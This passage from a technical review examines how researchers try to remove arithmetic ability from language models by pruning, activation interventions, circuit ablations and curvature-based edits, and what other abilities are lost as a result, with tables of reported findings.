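Harm "similar to" that of random pruning may still be considerable, because random pruning does harm too. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to three models in English, German, French and Hindi, and their figures show how large the losses are. They also dropped mathematics and other quantitative subjects from MMLU. If the text used to choose which weights to spare contains mathematics, weights that matter for mathematics are spared too.

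These are their English results with K at 1%. Guessing gives 25% on both RACE and MMLU.

| Model | Other task | Relative drop on GSM8K | Other task before | Relative drop on other task | Relative drop above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 96.2% | 37.9% | 2.1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 92.6% | 45.8% | 12.2% | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | RACE | 97.3% | 41.4% | 2.9% | 7% |
| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 96.6% | 71.0% | 6.8% | 10% |
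| Llama 3.1 8B | RACE | 98.0% | 44.8% | 4.7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 99.1% | 67.9% | 8.1% | 13% |

The models lost nearly all of their GSM8K performance and between 6% and 27% of their performance on the other tasks, which the method was meant to protect. The losses on those tasks are much smaller, but they aren't negligible. Shomali and colleagues don't report pruning random weights, so it isn't clear how much of the harm any pruning of this size would cause.

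In Llama 3.2 1B, the choice of K decides whether the method looks selective:

| K | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on RACE | Drop on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80–82% | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| 0.5% | 91–95% | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 92–94% | 20.1% | 27.5% |
| 15% | 92–97% | 13.7% | 13.8% |

At 0.5%, the model has lost almost all its mathematical ability. At 5%, its mathematics is hardly any worse, but it has also lost about 60% of its above-chance ability on each of the other two tasks. Christ and colleagues tried eight values of K for each model and reported the one that worked best, which ranged from 1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 15% for Llama 3.2 1B. They don't mention using separate questions to choose K, so the method would probably look somewhat less selective on new questions. Still, it works well over a range of small values of K, so its selectivity isn't just due to a lucky choice of K.

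The format of the tests is a bigger problem. To solve a GSM8K problem, a model has to write several correct steps in a row, and one mistake can ruin the answer. RACE and MMLU only require it to pick one of four options, and the five non-mathematical tasks among the eight extra ones don't require a long answer either. Pruning that mildly disrupts the model's writing could therefore ruin its GSM8K score and leave all the other scores nearly intact. Christ and colleagues give one reassuring example, in which the pruned Llama 3.2 1B could still write a coherent paragraph about a patient's diagnosis. A scored test, such as writing a multi-step argument without numbers, would be better evidence.

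Shomali and colleagues also pruned random portions of the selected weights. GSM8K performance fell roughly in proportion to the number pruned, so no small group of weights accounts for the effect. By contrast, one head out of 1,024 in Llama-7B was responsible for more than half of the model's accuracy on addition.

Contrasting mathematics with other text also works for whole neurons. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, scored each neuron by how much more active it is on GSM8K than on reading comprehension and dialogue, relative to its usual variation:

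$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{math}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_n}$$

Siam and colleagues used two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialised for mathematics. Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest scores reduced accuracy on GSM8K to almost zero, while removing the 10% with the lowest scores only reduced it from 94.5% to 92.2% in the 7-billion-parameter version. Answers to the reading and dialogue prompts stayed fairly similar to the original ones when the high-scoring neurons were removed, but the researchers didn't measure whether those answers were correct. On mathematics problems, the damaged models often repeated themselves endlessly or wrote nonsense, so this experiment doesn't show whether they could still add.

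### Mathematical reasoning or calculation?

Christ and colleagues aimed to remove mathematical reasoning, of which calculation is only one part. In one of their examples, Betty has half of the $100 she needs for a wallet, her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. The intact Llama 3.2 1B correctly works out that she needs $5 more. After pruning with RACE as the non-math text, the model keeps repeating that Betty's relatives gave her $15 and never attempts a calculation, so the example doesn't show whether it could still work out 100 − 95.

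The outputs that Shomali and colleagues published after pruning are more mixed. Two contain calculation errors, 16 − 3 = 8 and 3 + 3 = 5. But in a problem about a 60-mile bicycle trip, the model correctly calculates 60 − 20 = 40, repeats it, and fails to subtract another 15. Calculation and reasoning both seem to have suffered, but a few examples can't show how much each contributes to the fall in the score.

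The scaling experiments provide some evidence that the weights help with calculation. Shomali and colleagues report that, for most problems a model got right only after scaling, its earlier solution had contained an arithmetic error and its reasoning changed little. For instance, Llama 3.2 1B added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734 before scaling, and got the correct sum, 694, afterward.

Even if pruning damaged only calculation, GSM8K scores would exaggerate the damage, because each problem takes several calculations. If a problem takes four and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves only one problem in sixteen, or about 6%. A model that scores close to zero may therefore still be able to do many sums.

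The score also depends on how a model presents its answers. When Shomali and colleagues pruned about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, its GSM8K score rose from 73.5% to about 88%, mainly because the model started to follow the format of the worked examples. Under a more lenient rule for finding the answer in the text, the relative gain was 4.7% instead of 19.3%.

Testing a model pruned with MathNeuro on plain sums with one-token answers would show whether calculation is among the abilities it has lost. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) includes a test of this kind for a much cruder intervention, the removal of whole layers. Both accuracy and the probability of the right answer dropped substantially when layers near the middle were removed. Since the models didn't have to write any working, this drop shows that arithmetic itself had deteriorated. Removing many of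 the same layers also lowered GSM8K scores.

An experimenter who wanted to remove only calculation would also need to choose the weights using different texts. GSM8K requires arithmetic and RACE does not, but GSM8K also has many more numerals, a different style and worked solutions. A weight that only helps the model read "48" could easily end up on the mathematics list but not the RACE list. Pairing "The sum of 27 and 64 is" with "The larger of 27 and 64 is" would put such weights on both lists, and the method would then spare them. Christ and colleagues did not test whether their pruned models could still copy or compare numbers.

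### Shifting neurons and blocking questions

Li and colleagues intervene while the model runs and leave its weights unchanged. They argue that pruning is too imprecise because neurons have several uses. In Gemma-2b, for example, they found two neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords but also to numbers.

Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records each neuron's input on a skill to forget, such as GSM8K, and on a skill to retain, such as the Python exercises in a set called MBPP. It summarises each set of values as a bell curve, with means $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ and standard deviations $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_r$. When the model later processes a prompt, the method checks which curve makes the current value $v$ more likely. If it is the curve for the skill to forget, the method usually replaces $v$ with

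$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r \, \frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron's input averages 4 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.5. An input of $v = 5$ is one standard deviation above the mathematics mean, so the method may change it to 0.5, one standard deviation below the code mean. It does so with probability $p_f/(p_f + p_r)$, where $p_f$ and $p_r$ are the heights of the mathematics and code distributions at $v$. Li and colleagues adjusted only the 0.5% to 3% of neurons whose means differed most. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill, but slightly reduced the retained skill and had little effect on MMLU.

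Key Space Detection looks at all the neurons of an MLP together. It records their activations on the last token of each GSM8K question and calculates every neuron's mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. These define a box with one dimension per neuron, and a new set of activations $v$ is inside it if

$$|v_i - \mu_i| < \alpha\,\sigma_i \quad \text{for every neuron } i$$

If the activations fall inside the box at any step, the program stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." The experimenter sets the size of the box with $\alpha$. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with $\alpha = 15$ contained nearly all the mathematics questions, and Python questions began to fall inside the box only when $\alpha$ exceeded 20. $\alpha$ has to be this large because a question falls outside the box if even one neuron is outside its range.

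Li and colleagues report that, for most skills, Key Space Detection lowered performance on the target by over 80% and on everything else by less than 10%. For each experiment they ran three trials and reported the best. In Llama-3-70B, they blocked mathematics and Python at the same time:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (stricter checks of the code) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
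| MMLU | 64.9% | 64.8% |

They also tried an existing pruning method, Selective Pruning, which removes neurons that matter more for one dataset than for another. It could remove mathematics and keep Python, but when they used it to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing as little as 0.01% of their neurons. Mathematics and code may share neurons, as Li and colleagues suggest, but that alone doesn't explain why only the attempt to remove Python failed.

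In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) later used retraining to remove coding ability while keeping most mathematical ability. They trained a small set of weight changes on code the model had written and subtracted it from the model, then trained another set on GSM8K and added it to protect mathematics. Llama-3-8B's score on MBPP fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, but its GSM8K score also fell, from 74.4% to 65.1%. With another method, RMU, the model scored 74.6% on GSM8K but still solved 20.6% of the MBPP exercises. Among these methods, every one that removed nearly all coding ability also lowered the mathematics score.

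### Why refusing is not removal

Key Space Detection has the best figures of these methods because it changes the model least. It leaves the weights alone and alters activations only for questions inside the box. Li and colleagues present this as a guarantee that other abilities are safe, but it also means the model can still do any sum outside the box exactly as before. The box comes from GSM8K questions, so a bare "47 + 38 =", a sum inside a Python program or a question about which month comes six months after August may well fall outside it.

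Judging by its MMLU score, Llama-3-70B could probably still answer most of the mathematics questions in MMLU while the program was blocking those in GSM8K. MMLU includes questions on elementary mathematics and other quantitative subjects. If these made up just 5% of the test, and accuracy on them fell from 45% to the 25% expected from guessing, the total score would fall by one percentage point, but it fell by only 0.1.

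The check filters inputs, using the model's own activations to recognise which ones to block. A refusal scores zero on GSM8K, as a wrong answer does, but it doesn't show what the model can calculate. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the check and recover the original ability. The check may also block questions that need no calculation if they resemble GSM8K closely enough.

Neuron Adjust is closer to an ablation because the model still answers, using altered activations. But its effect ends when it is switched off, and unlike zeroing, it can't easily be made permanent because its changes depend on each input.

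Two newer papers, neither of which deals with arithmetic, differ on whether to modify the model itself. *UNBIND* (2026) also recognises target-related activity while a model runs and leaves the weights fixed, but it alters the activity instead of refusing to answer. It cut the reproduction of targeted code by 97 to 99% and largely preserved general coding ability, so it suppresses particular code rather than the skill of programming. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) argues that measures applied at run time don't necessarily change what a model represents internally, so suppressed abilities may be recoverable. Its method modifies the model and targets dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

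## What else fails when arithmetic is removed

Tests of reading and general knowledge, such as those used to check MathNeuro, can reveal broad damage, but they do not reliably show which abilities share components with arithmetic. A more direct approach is to locate the circuits for several tasks in the same model, ablate them one at a time, and test every task after each ablation.

### Ablating one task's circuit and testing another

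*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports an experiment of this kind on five models of 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. It uses six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating expressions like "true and (false or true)", completing a sentence with the right name (the IOI task), finding an object's colour in a short passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers estimated how much each component contributes to the right answer and listed the top 10%. A task's circuit is the set of components on at least half of its lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. Then they zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples of every task.

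They repeated everything with two methods of estimating contributions. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the original and altered prompts, so it is less likely to miss a component whose slope is zero at one point. RelP replaces the slope with a score traced back from the answer through the network using modified rules.

The specificity gap measures how much more a task suffers from losing its own circuit than from losing another task's. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the number of percentage points that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates the circuit for task $B$, then with six tasks

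$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Circuit ablated | Points lost on addition | Points lost on logic | Points lost on science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 90 | 35 | 45 |
| Logic | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Science | 30 | 10 | 50 |

Ablating the addition circuit lowers addition performance by 90 points, while ablating one of the other circuits lowers it by 25 on average, so addition's specificity gap is 65 points. A gap of zero would mean that the addition circuit matters no more to addition than the other circuits do on average.

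The real gaps, averaged over the six tasks, were:

| Model | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
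| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are hardly specific, except for those that RelP finds in the Gemma models. Circuits of neurons are much more specific. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with average gaps of 1.6, 6.9, 36.1 and 30.7.

### Why whole blocks are too coarse

The size of the circuits explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them. The circuits for the other tasks are nearly as large and contain mostly the same blocks. Ablating any one circuit therefore removes most of the model's MLPs, so it isn't surprising that every task fails. A matched random control is also impossible, because only two MLP blocks are outside the addition circuit.

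Llama 3.2 3B has more components to choose from, but its six circuits still share 17, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. One of these heads gives 34% of its attention to the digits in an addition and 47% to the names in an IOI sentence. It seems to fetch whatever the current task needs, so removing it to disable addition would also affect the other tasks.

When the addition circuit included only the top 1% of components instead of the top 10%, it was specific to addition in most models. In the Gemma models, this smaller circuit was mostly in the last few layers, while the circuits for the other tasks were mostly in earlier ones. So some heads and blocks matter particularly for addition, but a larger circuit also includes many that every task needs.

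### Few neurons recur, but those few matter

A different problem with neuron circuits is that the important neurons vary from one example to the next. For the typical task and model, the neurons in the task's circuit made up only 3.9% (EAP-IG) or 4.5% (RelP) of the neurons listed for a single example. For heads and blocks, the corresponding figures were 88.6% and 78.4%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* concludes that neuron circuits are too fine-grained to describe how a model does a task in general.

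For addition, this fits the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But an ablation can work without a complete description of the task. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit has about 850 neurons, or 0.4% of the total, and zeroing them eliminated the model's accuracy on addition. On average, another task's circuit shares only about 25 of these neurons. This agrees with the 320 neurons that Du and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B, although the two teams used different models and selection methods.

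The researchers also tried features in Gemma 2 2B. These features are units in a separate network trained to rewrite the model's running state with only a small number of units active. Features were about as specific as neurons and, for addition, far more consistent. Features that recur across sums made up 41% of the features listed for a single sum, compared with 4% for neurons. A fixed set of features might therefore be a better target for removing addition than a fixed set of neurons, but this needs testing on other models.

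The specificity gap compares how different ablations affect one task, but anyone who wants to remove arithmetic needs to know how one ablation affects different tasks. In the invented example, addition has a gap of 65, yet ablating the addition circuit also lowers the logic score by 35 points and the science score by 45. The gap would still be 65 if neither score had dropped. A high gap for addition shows that the other tasks' circuits can be removed without destroying addition, not that the addition circuit can be removed without harming the other tasks.

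### Components that only addition needs

Another part of the same experiment does measure how one ablation affects other tasks. The researchers compared the circuits of heads and blocks for two tasks at a time. They separately ablated the components that both tasks use and those that only one uses. This time they counted a component as part of a circuit only if it was on the list for every example.

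Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, however, ablating the shared components did the most harm, and ablating the components exclusive to one task's circuit hurt other tasks about as much as that task, or more.

Researchers can identify heads and blocks that matter far more for addition than for the other tasks, even though the full circuits look almost interchangeable. MathNeuro applies the same idea to individual weights.

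A 25% relative drop in accuracy is still serious. Llama 3.2 3B answers 85% of the easy science questions correctly, and a drop of that size would leave it at 64%. Since guessing gives about 25%, the model would have lost 35% of its above-chance accuracy. On the colour task, where it starts at 100%, it would lose a third. MathNeuro's above-chance losses on reading and general knowledge were smaller, though the tasks and models were different.

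"Exclusive" here means that a component is absent from the circuit of one other task, so it may still belong to the circuits of the remaining four. Ablating only components that are absent from all five circuits would probably harm the other tasks less, but there might be too few of them to disable addition.

Addition is the only one of the six tasks that involves numbers, so the other five don't test whether a model that can't add can still compare two numbers or even read a numeral.

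### Separate circuits for language and arithmetic

Testing more tasks that use the same numbers without calculation would help distinguish these possibilities. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier on the running state to tell arithmetic from other text. In Gemma-2-9b, it was right every time at every layer after the initial token vectors, even when the sums were written in words. But classifiers could also perfectly separate questions with numerical answers from other text, so different kinds of input may be easy to tell apart even if the model processes them with the same parts. The classifier also classed every GSM8K word problem as language, although solving one requires arithmetic. The researchers note that a causal test is still needed.

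The same team reported one in October 2026. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, located circuits for ten tasks in five models. Two tasks are sums like 2 * 1 + 3, in symbols or in words, and one is solving word problems. Three others use arithmetic expressions but need no calculation:

- writing an expression out in words
- turning an expression in words back into symbols
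- naming the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5.

The remaining four are about language. The model has to find the main word of the smallest phrase in a sentence, make a verb agree with its subject, choose between "he" and "she", or name a category (as in "Roses, and other flowers").

Writing out 2 * 1 + 3 in words is a particularly good task to compare with calculating its value, because both tasks use the same expression. If the two tasks have different circuits, the difference can't come from the numerals and signs in the input.

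Each circuit consists of the 2.5% of connections between components that matter most for a task. To test whether the circuit for one task can perform another, Kisako and colleagues kept only that circuit's connections as they were and patched all the others with values from an altered prompt. They measured the result by faithfulness, for which the full model scores 1. These are some of the scores for Qwen3-8B:

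| Circuit kept | Calculating | Writing out in words | Naming the first step | Finding the main word | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Writing out in words | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Naming the first step | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Finding the main word | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

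The circuit for calculation does not work for verb agreement or for finding the main word of a phrase. It does work for sums written in words, where it scores 0.53, close to the 0.57 scored by the circuit found using those sums. Circuits for different tasks share few connections, unless the tasks are closely related, such as sums written in symbols and sums written in words. Kisako and colleagues conclude that models process language and arithmetic with largely separate circuits.

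The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for verb agreement scores 0.24 on calculating, which is 40% of the calculating circuit's score. The proportion is the same in Llama-3.1-8B but only about 5% in Gemma 2 2B. Some connections that support grammar may also carry general information that helps with calculating.

Calculating also overlaps considerably with writing expressions out. The circuit for writing out scores 0.48 on calculating, which is 80% of the calculating circuit's own score. This may be partly because the circuit includes 2.5% of connections, which is more than writing out requires. When the researchers instead used the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 on its own task, the circuits for writing out were worse at calculating. Some overlap is to be expected, though, because both tasks require the model to read the numerals and signs.

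The calculating circuit is incomplete, since it scores only 0.60 on its own task. The test also covers only the first token of the answer, which is the first digit for Qwen models and sums written in symbols.

### Why a circuit that can't do a task may still be necessary for it

This experiment disables everything in the model except a circuit, so it tests whether the circuit is sufficient and doesn't show what would fail without it.

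Suppose that calculating requires parts X and Y, and verb agreement requires parts X and Z. If only X and Y are working, the model can calculate but can't make verbs agree, because Z is missing. If only X and Z are working, the reverse is true. The two circuits would then look separate in a test like this one, even though they share X. Removing the calculating circuit would therefore ruin verb agreement too.

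Low overlap between circuits makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kisako and colleagues suggest that a few connections may be important to several tasks. If so, counting shared connections would underestimate how much the tasks depend on each other.

These results do not necessarily conflict with the heavily overlapping circuits in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, because the two experiments measured different things. Two tasks can share an MLP block but not its connections, with the block's input coming from different heads and its output going to different places for each task. If this is usually the case, cutting connections should remove arithmetic more selectively than removing whole blocks, though neither experiment tested this.

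### An edit that damaged arithmetic by accident

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) describe an edit meant to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training text. They chose what to remove without using any arithmetic problems, but the edit also made the model's arithmetic much worse.

The edit relies on the curvature of the loss, where the loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Curvature is high in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. Directions that matter for many kinds of text have high average curvature, while those that matter for only a few passages have low average curvature because they make no difference to most text. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore stop the model from reciting particular passages and leave its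 general abilities intact.

To do this, Merullo and colleagues write a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of components and estimate the curvature of each:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a pattern in the matrix's input, and $\mu_j$ is its average strength. $u_i$ is a pattern in the matrix's output, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the loss responds to it. $C_{ij}$ is how much of the combination of these two patterns the matrix contains. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total curvature, and sets the others to zero. If four components had curvatures of 45, 25, 20 and 10, it would keep the first two.

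They applied this to two of the three weight matrices in the MLPs of layers 23, 24 and 25. The model recited 99.9% of the test passages exactly before the edit and 3.4% after it. Its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the edit also caused some general damage.

For comparison, they also applied Balanced Subnet (BSN), an existing method that learns which individual MLP weights to switch off to prevent recitation. It raised perplexity to 23.6, about as much as the curvature edit did. These are some of the scores, in percent:

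| Task | Before | After curvature edit | After BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects in a list | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| The same with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Questions about dates | 62.8 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
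| True-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |
| Choosing the normal order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 84.0 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The curvature edit lowered the score on multi-step arithmetic by 60% and on GSM8K by 34%. On the main groups of tasks that Merullo and colleagues compare, the model's scores after the edit were 66 to 74% of the original in mathematics, 74 to 86% in recalling facts from memory, 93 to 99% when the answer was in a text it could consult, and 95 to 106% in logical reasoning.

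In one GSM8K problem, the edited model reasoned about the number of sheep in three cities exactly as the original model did. It correctly calculated 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160, but then gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Not every answer was this similar to the original, but the example shows that the edit can disrupt a calculation without disrupting the reasoning around it. This makes the damage to GSM8K performance easier to interpret than the damage from MathNeuro, whose pruned models sometimes repeated themselves without attempting a calculation.

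### Could arithmetic simply be more fragile?

BSN lowered the score on adjective order from 77.2% to 58.8%. Guessing gives 50%, so BSN removed about two-thirds of the model's above-chance ability, compared with 16% for the curvature edit. The curvature edit did more damage to multi-step arithmetic, lowering the score by 60%, compared with 7% for BSN.

This is a double dissociation between arithmetic and a test of language in the same model. The ablations have similar effects on perplexity, so the fragility of arithmetic alone can't explain the damage to it.

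Models edited with BSN sometimes produce nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over. This may explain the low scores on adjective order and sport, rather than any loss of knowledge about language. Even so, the arithmetic scores held up under an edit harmful enough to disrupt other tasks.

A typical object-counting question lists several kinds of thing, some in twos or threes, and asks for the total. The score on these questions fell by 37% after the curvature edit, which makes sense if the model has to add up the quantities. But it also fell by 27% after BSN, which left multi-step arithmetic almost intact, so some of the loss may be unrelated to adding.

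Scores on date questions fell by only about three points after each edit. Feucht and colleagues saw a much larger effect on questions about months when they zeroed 28 neurons involved in addition. The date questions here may need less calculation, or the edited model may still be good enough at small sums to answer them.

### Do facts and sums depend on the same parts?

Arithmetic and factual recall both got worse after the curvature edit, but that alone doesn't show that they use the same mechanism. Two unrelated abilities can each depend on directions that are rarely important for other text, and the edit would then damage both.

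Stolfo and colleagues' experiment on GPT-J suggests that sums and factual questions rely on different parts of the model, since the coordinates that mattered most for each overlapped only as much as expected by chance. However, the experiment used another model and examined only one MLP.

Merullo and colleagues consider two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. At this size, the model may have memorised many of the problems, or it may calculate the answers with precise mechanisms that are rarely used for other text. Either would leave arithmetic in low-curvature directions. Testing the edited model separately on common sums and on sums it is unlikely to have seen could distinguish the two explanations, because losing memorised answers should mostly reduce accuracy on the common sums.

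In either case, low curvature is too broad a criterion for removing arithmetic alone. After the edit, the model kept about two-thirds of its GSM8K score but lost up to a quarter of its score on facts. An experimenter would have to combine this criterion with a comparison between sums and factual questions to remove only the directions that matter for sums.

### Heads for sequences of numbers and months

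Continuing a sequence may use some of the same parts of a model as arithmetic, even though continuing "1 2 3" takes hardly any calculation and continuing "January February March" doesn't involve numbers at all. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for the heads that models use to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months.

They started with GPT-2 Small. For each type of sequence, they removed components one at a time, discarding any that the model could do without, until only the necessary ones remained. The three resulting circuits had several important heads in common, which seem to work as follows:

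1. Head 4.4 detects items that follow one another in a sequence.
2. Head 7.11 passes this information to the last token.
3. Head 9.1 attends to the most recent item and promotes the next one, and the MLP in layer 9 appears to do most of the work of finding it.

Removing head 4.4 from the circuits lowered performance by 33% on numerals, 34% on number words and 73% on months.

LLaMA2-7B has similar heads, the most important being 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. None of these is among the four heads that Zhang and colleagues found attending to operands and operators in the same model, so the two tasks depend on at least partly different heads.

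The complete circuits are much larger, with 80 to 90 heads for each type of sequence. Lan and colleagues zeroed all the heads of one circuit and tested the model on 50 problems of each kind. They compared the results with those of zeroing 100 random heads, averaged over 50 draws. The table shows the percentage of problems the model got wrong:

| Problems | Numeral heads zeroed | Number-word heads zeroed | Month heads zeroed | 100 random heads zeroed |
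|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences that go up by 1 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 3% |
| Sequences that go up by 10 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Two-digit addition | 98% | 100% | 100% | 32.8% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 96% | 92% | 94% | 20% |

The model got every addition wrong without the heads it uses to continue a list of months. The random control is fairly strict because it removes more heads than any of the circuits contain. Removing random heads made the model fail a third of the additions but almost none of the simple sequences, so addition is more easily disrupted than sequences are.

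Lan and colleagues conclude that the tasks share circuits. But all the tests in this table involve numbers, so it isn't clear whether the damaged model could still do anything else. Removing about 8% of a model's heads, without trying to spare the ones other tasks need, could have disabled far more than sequences and sums. After losing the month heads, the model could still begin a numbered list of months, but it repeated some and skipped others. This suggests it could still write recognisable text, but this is only one example.

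These ablations also removed heads chosen for their role in continuing sequences, then tested the model on arithmetic. To find out whether removing arithmetic would stop a model from continuing a sequence, an experimenter would have to ablate heads chosen for their role in addition and test the model on sequences. Addition may depend on only a fraction of the 80 to 90 heads.

A smaller ablation had a more limited effect on problems about months and dates. Lan and colleagues removed only heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 and asked questions like "If this month is April, and 9 months pass, what month is it?" The intact model had answered all 43 of these correctly. It got 37% wrong without the three heads, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. On questions about the date a given number of days later, it got 24% wrong, compared with 9% for random heads. The wrong dates were often in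 the right month and only a few days off. This fits a loss of precise calculation better than a failure to understand the question, although the effects are modest and come from only about 40 questions of each kind.

### Numerical abilities that remain untested

None of these studies tested whether a model with its arithmetic ablated could tell which of two numbers is larger, estimate a quantity, or repeat a number from the prompt. They therefore can't rule out a wider loss of numerical ability, like that of Butterworth's patient.

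What else fails probably depends on which parts are removed. Removing heads that deliver operands could stop a model from comparing 48 with 53 as well as from adding them, unless those heads deliver operands only for sums. Removing late neurons that promote particular results should affect comparison less, since the answer to a comparison is already in the prompt. But if those neurons help the model write any number, removing them could also impair comparison and copying.

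The table below brings together the abilities that researchers have tested. "Above chance" means that the loss takes guessing into account.

| Ability | Result | What the researchers removed | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities questions | Survived: 42.9% before, 42.6% after | Key heads for sums (Zhang and colleagues) | LLaMA2-7B |
| Reading comprehension | Mostly survived: 6–11% lost above chance | Weights chosen by MathNeuro (Shomali and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B |
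| Science questions, logic, names and colours | Impaired: 25% lost on average | Components exclusive to addition (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) | Five models of up to 4 billion parameters |
| Recalling facts from memory | Impaired: 14–26% lost | Low-curvature directions (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B |
| Finding facts in a text | Survived: 1–7% lost | Low-curvature directions (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B |
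| Logical reasoning | Survived: between 5% lost and 6% gained | Low-curvature directions (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B |
| Counting listed objects | Impaired: 37% lost | Low-curvature directions (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B |
| General questions about dates | Mostly survived: 5% lost | Low-curvature directions (Merullo and colleagues) | OLMo-2 7B |
| Adding months to a month | Impaired: 61% lost above chance | 28 neurons for addition (Feucht and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B |
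| Continuing number sequences | Failed, but the heads were chosen for sequences | 80–90 heads (Lan and colleagues) | LLaMA2-7B |
| Writing expressions out in words | Not tested by removal | None; the circuit partly supports calculating (Kisako and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B and four others |
| Copying a number | Not tested in these studies | – | – |
| Comparing two numbers | Not tested in these studies | – | – |
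| Estimating a quantity | Not tested in these studies | – | – |

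## Telling lost calculation from a blocked answer

A model that gets sums wrong after an ablation may still be able to calculate. It may work out the result but fail to copy it into the answer, or it may still be able to reach the result by another route. Conversely, a model can keep answering correctly after losing a part it normally uses. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so they need further tests.

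### Copying a result instead of calculating it

When a model writes out its working, or chain of thought, the result usually appears in the text before the final answer. At that point the model only has to copy it. *The Readout Shortcut* tested how much small models rely on this, using instruction-following versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B. The experiment took GSM8K problems that each model could solve, supplied the working with some of its numbers changed, and let the model write only the final answer. These are the percentages of correct answers (the rows cover slightly different sets of problems):

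| Working supplied | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps wrong, final result right | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Steps right, final result wrong | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Steps right, final result cut off | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |

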